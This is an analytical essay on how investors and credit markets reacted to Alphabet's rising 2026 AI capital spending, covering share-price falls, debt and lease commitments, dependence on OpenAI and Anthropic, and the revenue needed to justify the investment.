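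Alphabet raised its spending plan by $15 billion. Even if investors expected all of it to go on servers that would earn nothing, the company should have lost no more than $15 billion in value. If Alphabet was only buying equipment a year early that it had planned to buy in 2027, the cost was about $750 million at an interest rate of 5%. The market value lost was at least 13 times the extra spending, so investors must have changed their minds about something larger than the increase itself.

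Investors may have come to expect much more spending in later years. If they thought each additional dollar of capex would bring in cash worth only 70 cents today, they would have to expect about $670 billion of additional capex to justify a $200 billion loss in market value. That is a lot, but Alphabet's purchase commitments had grown by nearly $500 billion in the second quarter alone. Or investors may have expected the same spending to earn less. A 20-cent reduction in the value of each dollar, over $1 trillion of planned capex, would also justify a $200 billion loss.

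A small change in long-term expectations would also be enough to explain the fall. A common formula values a company by dividing the cash it can pay shareholders next year by the difference between the return they demand and the rate at which that cash will grow. If the difference is 3 percentage points, the company is worth 33.3 times next year's cash. If it widens to 3.15 points, the multiple falls to 31.7, almost 5% less. Lowering the estimate of Alphabet's annual long-term growth by 0.15 points would therefore reduce its value by about $200 billion.

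A share price can also fall while investors still expect the data centers to make money. Suppose Millbrook's shareholders believe that its $60 million of servers will bring in cash worth $90 million today. Its market value already includes the $30 million gain. If they then lower their estimate to $75 million, Millbrook's market value falls by $15 million, even though they still think the servers are worth $15 million more than they cost.

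Analysts' forecasts suggest that the July fall in Alphabet's share price was not caused by lower expectations for 2026 sales. Kataria found that analysts raised their estimates of Google Cloud's 2026 revenue by 9.3% and of its operating income by 15.5% after the results. They also raised their forecasts of Alphabet's total revenue for the year by 2%, to $497.9 billion, and of its capex by 7.5%, or about $14 billion. Investors were presumably worried about later years, or about how much of the additional revenue would be left after costs.

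### Other explanations for the July fall

Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* found no clear single cause for the market reaction. It offered three guesses: the higher capital spending guidance, the negative free cash flow, and an operating margin below the first quarter's. SiliconANGLE's report adds earnings and Search revenue that were slightly below estimates, the plan to rent computing capacity from other companies, and the delay of an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

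| Possible cause | Amount directly involved | Share of the $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capex guidance for 2026 | $15 billion | 7.5% |
| A year of renting chips from SpaceX | $11 billion | 5.5% |
| Negative free cash flow in the quarter | $5.9 billion | 3% |
| Adjusted earnings of $2.85 a share instead of $2.89 | $0.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Search revenue of $63.3 billion instead of $63.4 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.05% |

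All five together would account for about a sixth of the loss, and they overlap. Each could explain more only if it changed what investors expected for later years, which some were more likely to do than others.

The capex guidance is a strong candidate for the cause of the after-hours fall because it came with a repeated warning that spending would rise significantly in 2027, but the timing is less clear. Rachel Winter of the wealth manager Killik & Co, quoted in The News International, read a drop of about 3.5% "when the results came out" as a sign of concern about the level of spending. Ashkenazi gave the new guidance later, on the call that followed the results. If Winter's timing is exact, much of the fall came before investors knew the new range.

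Alphabet's results showed negative free cash flow. This was new for the company, so it may have changed how some investors thought of it. But second-quarter capital spending, the largest reason for the shortfall, was almost exactly what analysts had forecast, so only the weak operating cash flow could have surprised them.

Alphabet's operating margin was 34%, 1.6 points higher than a year earlier, and its operating income was broadly in line with forecasts. According to Kataria's figures, Cloud's operating income was 26.3%, or about $1.8 billion, above expectations. If Alphabet's total was only in line, the rest of the company must have earned roughly $1.8 billion less than analysts expected. Some of that shortfall may be research costs for AI models, which Alphabet does not charge to Cloud. Investors who noticed the shortfall had a reason to sell that did not depend on the new capex guidance.

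Search revenue missed estimates by too little to matter, and SiliconANGLE's figure may be unreliable because the same article misstates Cloud revenue as $22.4 billion instead of $24.8 billion. Ashkenazi's warning that Search would face harder comparisons in the third quarter mattered more. Search growth did slow sharply in that quarter, so some investors may have sold in July because they expected the slowdown.

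After Ashkenazi described the plan to rent more capacity, shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius rose 4% and 5% in after-hours trading. Renting would be a serious problem for Alphabet only if it lasted for years, and the company presented it as temporary.

The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is the weakest explanation for the fall. The press had reported it earlier in July, so the share price on 22 July should already have reflected it. On the call, Pichai said the model was in testing and that Google was devoting much of its computing power to its successor, Gemini 4. That may have disappointed investors hoping for a release date, but it is unlikely to explain a $200 billion fall in market value.

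Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, gave SiliconANGLE a different explanation. He argued that because Alphabet now borrows regularly, its AI investments have to earn more than "a funding cost that keeps moving higher". This fits the rise in bond yields on 23 July. However, nearly all of Alphabet's debt has fixed rates, and interest takes up little of its profit. The return that shareholders demand also tends to rise with bond yields, which affects the value of the whole company and so probably mattered more than the interest bill.

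The best-supported explanations for the market reaction are higher expected spending after 2026 and weaker profit outside Cloud. Investors learned of both on the same evening, so daily share prices cannot show how much each contributed.

### A larger fall without a higher forecast

On 28 October Alphabet left its 2026 guidance unchanged, and its shares did much worse than in July. They fell more than 10% after hours, to $289.95, and closed 12.6% lower the next day. The Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that it was the worst day for the Class A shares since they began trading in 2004. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value. Only Nvidia has ever lost more in a day, $589 billion in January 2025, according to *Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026) by the Austrian news agency APA.

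The wider market explains very little of this fall. The Nasdaq fell 1.4%, which leaves Alphabet with an abnormal fall of more than 11 percentage points, or about $450 billion. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose, and the index would have risen without Alphabet. Oil prices and bond yields, which complicated the July estimate, both fell.

Alphabet had also raised its capital spending guidance with its April results, but its shares rose 9.3% then, according to FinancialContent.

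| Results published in | Change in 2026 capex guidance | Cloud growth | Search growth | Free cash flow in the quarter | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +$5 billion | 63% | 19% | $10.1 billion | +9.3% |
| July | +$15 billion | 82% | 17% | –$5.9 billion | About –7% |
| October | None | 103% | 12% | –$9.1 billion | –12.6% |

The reaction got worse each time even though Cloud grew faster each time, and the worst reaction came when guidance was not raised. A higher forecast for the current year is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large fall. Search growth and free cash flow both deteriorated as the reactions worsened, so three sets of results cannot show which mattered more. Share prices also depend on how results compare with expectations, which the table leaves out.

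Those differences were large in October, when earnings without the loss on Alphabet's shareholdings were 33 cents a share, or 11%, below the forecast given in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Big Alphabet Miss*. The abnormal fall in the share price was almost the same size. If investors expected profit to stay 11% below their earlier forecasts and valued each dollar of it as before, this alone would explain the fall. They may have been too pessimistic, since about 8 cents of the shortfall came from the $1 billion charge for European fines, which should not recur. In July the equivalent shortfall was 1.4%, far less than the 5-point fall.

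Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the slowdown in Search mattered more than anything else in the October results. The revenue shortfall was only about $1.7 billion in the quarter, but a lasting slowdown in Alphabet's most profitable business would reduce the company's value and make its building program harder to fund.

APA quotes a different view from Jochen Stanzl, an analyst at Consorsbank, who said the market was rewarding spending discipline and punishing investment that cash flow did not cover. But Alphabet spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter, which should have helped the shares if capex alone had been the problem. Stanzl's argument fits free cash flow better, which missed forecasts because operating cash flow was so weak. Investors may also have been reacting to future spending, since Gerut puts expected capex for 2027 at $300 billion.

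The market reaction in October makes it harder to read the July fall simply as investors' judgment on an extra $15 billion of servers, though it does not prove that Search or cash flow also caused that fall.

### How investors treated the other big spenders

Microsoft and Meta published results on 29 July, a week after Alphabet. Microsoft's shares rose about 9% after hours. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) attributed this to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and to steady capital spending. Meta's shares fell more than 6%, according to 21世纪经济报道's *盘后公布财报，微软涨近9%，Meta跌超6%* (2026).

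| Company and results | Share price reaction | Measured | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July | About +9% | After hours | Revenue of $90.0 billion, against an expected $87.7 billion |
| Meta, July | More than –6% | After hours | Lower earnings |
| Microsoft, October | –0.2% | Close on 29 October | Azure growth of 48%; plans to sell bonds |
| Amazon, October | About –5% | After hours on 29 October | Results below expectations |

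Microsoft's gain in July shows that investors were not selling every company that spent heavily on AI. They may have accepted high capex as long as it did not keep exceeding the previous forecast, or they may have wanted to see customers paying for the computing. Meta fits the second explanation, because it uses most of its data centers for its own products and investors have questioned how it will recoup the cost, as The National's *Meta earnings slip as Microsoft beats expectations* (2026) notes. Alphabet does not fit it well, since its cloud revenue had just grown 82%.

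In October Microsoft's shares barely moved despite strong cloud growth. APA attributed this to news that the company was borrowing billions to invest. 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to raise at least $25 billion from bonds. The shares had already risen by about a quarter since the company's July results, from $425 in after-hours trading to about $530, so investors may have been expecting good news.

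Amazon fell 4.3% on 29 October, before it published its results, and about another 5% after hours, when those results disappointed. Meta rose 2% that day. Amazon's first fall is better evidence of how investors reacted to Alphabet's results than of how they viewed Amazon's own plans. The second followed results that were weak overall, so it cannot be attributed to spending.

If investors had concluded from Alphabet's results that AI data centers would not pay off, they should have expected fewer chip orders and sold Nvidia heavily. Nvidia fell only 0.8%, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 1.4%, the same as the Nasdaq. Caterpillar, which makes generators for data centers, did fall 9%, but it also reported revenue slightly below forecasts. Marvell, which makes data center chips, fell 13% amid reports that it was in talks to buy another company.

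Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, pointed out that shares in smaller companies rose on the same day. He took this as a sign that investors did not see problems with AI as problems for the whole market. The small fall in Nvidia's shares suggests that most investors did not expect Alphabet to stop buying equipment, though they could still have doubted that the spending would earn Alphabet's shareholders a good return.

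### The price after the October results

Alphabet's shares rose about 2% between the two falls, from about $318 on 23 July to about $325 on 28 October, while the Nasdaq gained 5.6%. If investors had overreacted in July, the shares should have caught up with the index by October. They had not, but this is weak evidence against an overreaction, because three months of other news could also have affected the price.

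| Date in 2026 | Alphabet share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May | $402.62 | Highest price in the year to October |
| 22 July | $342.09 | Close before second-quarter results |
| 23 July | About $318 | Close after second-quarter results |
| 28 October | About $325 | Close before third-quarter results |
| 29 October | About $284 | Close after third-quarter results |

At $284, the shares were at their lowest since late March, 29% below the May high and 17% below the close on 22 July. The Nasdaq had risen 2% since then. Alphabet was still worth about $3.5 trillion, so investors expected very large profits from it.

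A lower share price doesn't reduce Alphabet's cash, but it means the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount. Selling the remaining $27.6 billion of the at-the-market program would take about 97 million shares at $284, compared with 81 million at $342.09. The extra 16 million shares are only 0.1% of the company, so the fall does little to hinder the building program. The fall has done more harm to the investors who funded the program in June. The Alphabet Class A shares that Berkshire Hathaway bought were worth 19% less than it had paid, and each $1,000 of the matching preferred stock would convert into shares worth about $800 if the price were still $284 in 2029.

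## Credit markets: the Jefferies warning on debt

Bondholders care mainly about whether Alphabet can pay its debts, rather than how much its data centers earn for shareholders. On 24 July 2026, two days after Alphabet's results, ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026) described a warning about debt from *GREED & fear*, the newsletter of Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, credits Wood with a record of spotting bubbles, but that record is hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms he has raised.

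Wood wrote that hyperscalers had issued $194 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, so far in 2026. They had become the largest issuers of such bonds in the United States. Credit spreads, the extra yield that companies' bonds pay over government bonds, had widened for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Wood put the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers at about $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. He wrote that investors' questioning of the returns "has now begun and could well intensify".

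Wood expected demand for computing to keep rising even if investors became choosier about the pace and financing of the spending. He worried that the companies using the computing might never make money. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* quotes his reason, the "ongoing collapse in token pricing". By October the average price had fallen 52% from its May peak to $0.98 per million tokens, according to an index that 龙 cites in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, an account of Wood's next quarterly report. A lower price hurts an AI laboratory only if its costs fall more slowly, and the average also falls when users switch to cheaper models. The index is therefore a reason for concern about the laboratories' profits, but weak evidence of losses.

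### What a signed contract is worth

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle had a combined contract backlog of about $2.1 trillion at the end of March, 184% more than a year earlier. Investors had mostly treated the backlog as proof that customers wanted the data centers. Wood objects that these contracts are worth only as much as the customers can pay.

In October he added figures for the end of June. The backlog had reached $2.34 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both unprofitable, owed about half of it. That proportion is an average for the four cloud companies, and Alphabet's own may be higher or lower.

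| Share of their contracts that the two laboratories pay | What the $2.34 trillion backlog brings in |
|---|---|
| All | $2.34 trillion |
| Three-quarters | $2.05 trillion |
| Half | $1.76 trillion |
| None | $1.17 trillion |

A year earlier the whole backlog was about $820 billion. Even the figure in the last row is 43% higher, so other customers have also signed far more contracts than before. But the two laboratories could account for up to 77% of the increase, which makes the backlog's growth much weaker evidence of broad demand than its size suggests.

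Google also depends on the two laboratories for current sales. Jefferies' technology analysts estimate that the laboratories provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter, compared with 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon's cloud business. The analysts expected the figure for Amazon to reach 12–18% in the third quarter.

Alphabet does not publish the platform's revenue. If it was 80% of Google Cloud's $24.8 billion, the two laboratories paid about $8.9 billion and everyone else paid $15.9 billion, only 17% more than all of Cloud's customers paid a year earlier. The other customers' spending grew faster than that, because some of the 2025 revenue also came from the laboratories. If the laboratories paid $1.5 billion then, the rest of Cloud grew a healthy 31%, still far below the 82% growth of Cloud as a whole.

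### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The figure of about $70 billion that circulated a few weeks earlier was higher because investors had adjusted it to match Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud partners. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put annualized revenue at about $50 billion still at the end of November, although OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

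OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing and Anthropic to $517 billion, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026). OpenAI's commitments equal 15 years of its current revenue. If it had to pay them evenly over six years, at $125 billion a year, and could spend 60% of its revenue on computing, it would need annual revenue of $208 billion, a little over four times what it has now. At the past year's growth rate it would reach that in about 16 months, but at the pace of October and November it never would. Two months is too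 short a period to show which rate is the better guide.

Anthropic's revenue is a less direct measure of its ability to pay because it counts partners' sales in full, presumably including money the partners keep. Wood's October report says Anthropic, like OpenAI, is still burning cash. Anthropic's finances affect Alphabet in two ways, because it is a large cloud customer and presumably also Alphabet's largest private shareholding.

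For now both laboratories can cover their losses with money from investors. *Don't Look Up*, published in Where's Your Ed At by a persistent critic of the industry, puts the amount they have raised this year at nearly $250 billion. It also cites estimates from Wells Fargo, Barclays and UBS that the two will spend $197 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2027. The money raised exceeds that bill, but the laboratories have already spent some of it and have other costs. They look fairly likely to be able to pay in 2027, but paying in 2029 depends on much higher revenue or further fundraising of the same size.

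If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, Google would also struggle to find new tenants at the same price. The two companies are a large part of why computing is scarce, so prices would probably fall once their capacity came back on the market.

### How an investment returns as revenue and profit

Wood also questioned the hyperscalers' profits. A cloud company invests in a laboratory that buys computing from it, then reports a gain when the laboratory's valuation rises. Suppose Millbrook buys a tenth of a laboratory for $20 million. The laboratory spends the $20 million on Millbrook's computing, which costs Millbrook $12 million in cash to provide. A new investor then buys in at a price that values Millbrook's stake at $50 million.

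| Event, in millions | Millbrook's profit | Millbrook's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the stake | $0 | –$20 |
| Sells computing to the laboratory | +$8 | +$8 |
| Revalues the stake | +$30 | $0 |
| Total | +$38 | –$12 |

Millbrook reports a $38 million profit, but its cash has fallen by $12 million. Its accounts are correct, since the laboratory used the computing and an outsider set the new price. However, nobody has yet paid for anything the laboratory makes. If the laboratory fails, Millbrook loses a customer and a $50 million asset at the same time.

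Over the four quarters to June, the combined annual profit of four hyperscalers rose by $222 billion to $581 billion, while their non-operating income, which includes revaluation gains, rose by $224 billion. Wood concluded that revaluations could explain the whole increase in profit and called this a sign of financial engineering. His conclusion is somewhat too strong. If the $581 billion is profit after tax and the companies set aside 21% of their gains for tax, the gains explain about $177 billion of the increase, and the other $45 billion came from elsewhere.

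Some of the gains also came from outside the circular flow. Alphabet's $98.0 billion of other income in the second quarter equals 44% of the $224 billion, and press reports attributed most of that income to SpaceX. Google rents chips from SpaceX, so it pays SpaceX for computing rather than being paid for it.

The circular financing is also hard to measure because AI laboratories raise money from many investors and do not earmark it. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) gives Microsoft's sales to OpenAI as $24.1 billion in the year to June. Outside estimates equate that to 50% to 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. These figures show that Microsoft's AI revenue depends on one customer, but not how much of OpenAI's money originally came from Microsoft.

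### Estimates of the debt outside the balance sheet

The other hyperscalers have also committed to pay for future data centers and equipment, and most of these commitments, like Alphabet's, stay off the balance sheet until delivery. In February, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) counted $662 billion of them at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. In July, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) reported a total of $1.65 trillion for the same five companies, calculated by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

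Later counts are larger still. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports one by the bank Morgan Stanley, and All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reports a newer one by Moody's.

| Estimate | Amount | Companies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February | $662 billion | Five hyperscalers | Future rent on leases that had not begun by the end of 2025 |
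| Nikkei, July | $1.65 trillion | Five hyperscalers | Leases for data centers not yet operating, plus undelivered chips and servers under long-term contracts |
| Morgan Stanley, August | $2.8 trillion | The same five, Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion of leases not yet begun and $1.7 trillion of purchases |
| Moody's, September | $2.8 trillion | Five hyperscalers | Leases, purchases and guarantees |

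The fourfold rise in Moody's figure between February and September overstates the growth in obligations, because Moody's had widened its count. Leases alone grew by roughly 50% in half a year, from $662 billion to about $1 trillion by mid-2026. According to 龙, Wood's October report dates Nikkei's estimate to the end of June, but Yamada's article appeared before four of the five companies had published their second-quarter results, so the estimate misses most of the jump in Alphabet's purchase commitments.

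"Hidden debt" is a misleading name for these amounts, because companies disclose them in the notes to their accounts and will receive a building or a server in return. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a statement from David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, describing the leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet". The $662 billion is also an undiscounted total of many years' rent, so Moody's will add a smaller, discounted amount to its measure of debt.

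In other respects the $662 billion is too low. AI data centers often have short leases with options to renew, because the tenant does not know what equipment it will want in five years. To reassure the landlord, the tenant may promise that if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay the difference. Accountants count the rent for the renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70%. They count the guarantee only if the tenant will probably leave. When renewal is likely but not certain enough, they count neither, even though the tenant will owe more rent if it stays and may owe the guarantee if it leaves.

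Meta has such an arrangement. It agreed to about $12.3 billion of rent for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20 years. It also guaranteed the buildings' value at an amount that starts at $28 billion and declines over time. If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $24 billion and the buildings were worth $15 billion, it would owe up to $9 billion. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee.

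These promises also let other companies borrow. Morgan Stanley's analysts explain that developers and suppliers can raise loans against a hyperscaler's lease or purchase contract and build before the hyperscaler pays anything. The debt is on the borrower's books, but lenders made the loan because of the hyperscaler's credit. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said in October that the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*.

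### Reading the spreads

Hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which expects $279 billion for all of 2026. The 2026 total had reached $229 billion by the time of Wood's October report. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that S&P Global expects $400 billion for the year, but S&P's count includes related companies such as Nvidia.

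Credit spreads for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had risen by 13 to 16 basis points since early June. On $100 billion of new debt, an extra 15 basis points costs $150 million a year, about 0.1% of Alphabet's annual operating income, which is too little to stop data center construction.

They could still be a warning. A common approximation divides the spread by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default:

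yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ loss in a default

If lenders would lose 60% in a default, an extra 15 basis points correspond to an extra 0.25% chance of default a year. That is an upper limit, because it attributes the whole increase to fear of default. Investors also want a higher yield when they already own plenty of bonds from a group of companies that keeps selling more. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) lists the volume of bonds among the reasons for wide technology spreads, along with rising debt, doubts about returns and heavy hedging by investors.

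Janus Henderson, an asset manager, found that BBB-rated technology bonds had become cheaper relative to industrial bonds with the same rating, so the general level of corporate spreads is not the explanation. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* describes the reaction of spreads to the fall in AI shares as modest, but reports that spreads and AI shares had moved together much more closely since 21 July. Such a close link is normal for risky borrowers but unusual for the safest ones.

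Prices of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, moved further. In September the investment firm Apollo warned that hyperscalers' swap spreads had gone from level with banks' to 60 basis points above them, according to a headline in 华尔街见闻. That is hard to reconcile with Wood's figure of 13–16 points for three companies. Part of the difference may come from Oracle, a much weaker borrower than those three, or from the starting date.

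Demand for new bonds has also been mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that investors ordered nearly $5 of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar on offer in February, but less than $2 in July. In July, Amazon paid 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on the longest part of a $25 billion sale. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reported that Alphabet's $25 billion sale on 6 August drew about $115 billion of orders at the peak, or $4.60 for every dollar on offer. The spread on Alphabet's longest bond started at 1.55 percentage points and settled at 1.3.

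Alphabet had to offer more than some of its existing bonds were paying, and investors tend to inflate their orders when they expect to receive only part of them. But Alphabet could not have cut the spread by a quarter of a point during the sale if lenders had doubted the company. At least for Alphabet, the July weakness was a matter of price and timing.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies see a wide gap between the strongest and weakest of the five. The table combines Moody's February ratings with S&P's August views, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: S&P, maxi investimenti peseranno sui bilanci delle Big Tech Usa nel 2027* (2026).

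| Company | Moody's rating and outlook | S&P's view |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa (the highest), stable | Ample room before a downgrade |
| Alphabet | Aa2, stable | Ample room before a downgrade |
| Meta | Aa3, stable | Pressure on free cash flow, adequate flexibility |
| Amazon | A1, positive | Pressure on free cash flow, adequate flexibility |
| Oracle | Baa2, negative | Downgraded to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating |

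In July, Moody's saw no imminent risk to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings. But a high rating for Alphabet is poor evidence that its data centers will earn a good return, because Alphabet could repay its bonds with money from Search even if the data centers earned very little.

The ratings also depend partly on the optimistic case. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers, including Alphabet, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028. If these changes came two years late, the companies would need much more debt than the agency now expects.

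On 30 November Moody's forecast that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). Their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the twelve months to June. The five hyperscalers' adjusted debt was about $770 billion by mid-year, up from roughly $586 billion at the end of 2025. Moody's expects the debt to keep growing even though it does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027.

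### The comparison with 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks lent to home buyers who could make their payments only if house prices kept rising. Wood sees the same pattern in hyperscalers building data centers while relying on tenants' promises. He describes the contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic as concentrated, unsecured loans to companies that are burning cash.

He is right about the concentration. Half the money due under the four cloud companies' contracts has to come from the same two customers, even though the contracts look like four separate sources of revenue. Borrowing by developers and suppliers adds more debt that depends on the same demand. The risk resembles that of mortgage investors in 2008, who thought that thousands of separate borrowers protected them when all the borrowers depended on house prices.

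However, the contracts differ from loans because a bank hands over the money at the start. If Millbrook's customer fails the day after signing a $60 million contract, Millbrook has handed over nothing and still owns its servers. It loses only the difference between what it paid for equipment to serve that customer and what the equipment can earn elsewhere.

The cloud companies would lose about $290 billion if both laboratories failed after the companies had bought all the equipment for the laboratories' $1.17 trillion of contracts. This assumes that each dollar of contracts requires 50 cents of equipment and that the companies recover half of that cost from other tenants. The loss would be less than half of the $644 billion of yearly cash flow in Moody's figures. Banks in 2008 had far less to absorb their losses, relative to what they had lent.

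Banks also relied on very short loans, which their lenders could refuse to renew within days. Hyperscalers have mostly issued bonds that run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. Alphabet's lenders cannot demand early repayment just because they become nervous.

The laboratories are more exposed to nervous investors because they regularly need new money. So are the smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out, which Wood considers riskier than the hyperscalers. Moody's expects higher financing costs to hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers most. A credit squeeze would probably hurt Alphabet through customers who stopped paying and guarantees it had to honor before it had any trouble selling its own bonds.

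Wood's other comparison, with the Asian financial crisis of 1997, fits this risk better. In his account, Thailand's boom ended when creditors noticed the problem, and productivity had little to do with it. Alphabet's spreads would give little warning if the laboratories' investors lost confidence in a similar way, but shares in companies closer to the laboratories may react sooner. On 8 October, when the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue came out, CoreWeave fell 8% and Oracle 6% during the day, though neither had published any news about OpenAI.

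## Analysts' forecasts: the case against the spending and the case for it

Alphabet does not publish the return it earns on its AI spending. On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how management's view of the size and timing of that return had changed over the past year. Pichai replied that Alphabet had become "more bullish" and that companies had only begun to use AI. Ashkenazi said Alphabet would keep investing as long as the returns looked attractive. Neither gave a figure or a date. Both can see Alphabet's internal accounts, but they are also defending a plan they chose.

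Amazon told analysts that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five or six, according to 张 in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理*. If a server earns the same amount every year and pays back its cost in three, the investment returns about 24% a year over a six-year life, 20% over five years and 13% over four. If the server lasts only three years, it recovers its cost but earns no return. Alphabet has not given a comparable figure, so outsiders have to work out what its equipment would need to earn.

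### What $200 billion of assets must earn

If an investor wants a 10% annual return before tax on $200 billion of assets, the midpoint of Alphabet's 2026 guidance, the assets must produce $20 billion of operating profit a year after depreciation. Suppose also that running costs, including electricity, staff, research and sales, take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue.

| Yearly amounts, in billions | Assets last six years | Assets last four years |
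|---|---|---|
| Operating profit required | $20.0 | $20.0 |
| Depreciation | $33.3 | $50.0 |
| Running costs | $35.6 | $46.7 |
| Revenue required | $88.9 | $116.7 |

At its third-quarter rate, Google Cloud has revenue of about $123 billion a year. One year's capex would therefore have to bring in 72% as much revenue as all of Cloud does now, or 95% with the shorter life. If 40% of the money goes into buildings that last 25 years, the required revenue falls to $72 billion, or $89 billion with the shorter life. Some of that revenue could come from Search, which uses the same data centers.

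Cloud's current operating margin of 36% is too high to use in estimating the revenue needed to earn the $20 billion, because Cloud does not yet bear the full depreciation on the new equipment. At that margin, the required revenue would be only $55 billion. If the equipment lasts six years, annual depreciation and the $20 billion profit would take up $53 billion of that, leaving about $2 billion for running costs.

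The example is also somewhat stricter than it looks, because it requires a profit of 10% of the original cost every year even though depreciation gradually returns that cost to the owner. This amounts to earning about 15% a year on the money still invested. An investor who wanted only 10% a year on that remaining money would need $46 billion a year after running costs over six years, instead of $53 billion.

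### Goldman Sachs's estimate for the industry

In September 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a similar calculation for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It expected the six to spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. They would need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from it between 2028 and 2030 to earn a 15% return on invested capital.

Goldman measures computing capacity in gigawatts, the amount of power the equipment can draw. It assumes that each gigawatt costs $42 billion to build, with 70% going to computing equipment that lasts five years and 30% to land and buildings, which it depreciates over 15. It puts running costs at $836 million per gigawatt. The result is yearly depreciation of $276 billion and operating profit of $164 billion, or $129.5 billion after tax, according to 赵 in *高盛测算*.

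The 15% target is less demanding than it sounds. According to 张, Goldman calculates the return on average annual capex of $863 billion, although the companies will have spent twice that on the equipment. The after-tax return on the full $1.73 trillion is 7.5%. To earn 15% on the full amount, the companies would need revenue of $1.89 trillion, which is the 30% case in Goldman's range.

Scaled down to $200 billion of assets, Goldman's target is $19 billion of operating profit before tax, almost the same as the $20 billion in the example above. Its depreciation of $32 billion is also close to the six-year figure. But Goldman's calculation requires only $55 billion of revenue, because it assumes running costs of $4 billion, or 7% of revenue. That may be realistic for a company that rents out bare chips on long contracts, but it is too low for one that also pays for AI research, software and a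 sales force. If running costs were 40% of revenue, the six companies would need about $2.2 trillion in revenue over the three years instead of $1.42 trillion.

Alphabet accounts for $470 billion of the planned spending, more than any of the other companies. Goldman estimates that Alphabet needs revenue equal to 78% of its backlog, compared with 68% for Amazon and 40% for Microsoft. For Alphabet, that is about $400 billion over three years, or $133 billion a year, slightly more than Cloud's current annual revenue.

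Goldman cites the backlog in support of its case, but its comparison with the $400 billion required is too generous. Alphabet expects to receive about 55% of its $561 billion backlog by September 2028. If that revenue arrives evenly, about $193 billion of it will come before Goldman's three years begin in 2028, leaving $368 billion. Part of that remainder will come from TPU systems or from equipment bought in other years, and much of it probably depends on the two AI laboratories. However, Goldman also assumes that the backlog stops growing, when it has recently grown by about $50 billion a quarter. Alphabet therefore needs to keep signing contracts, but no faster than it has before.

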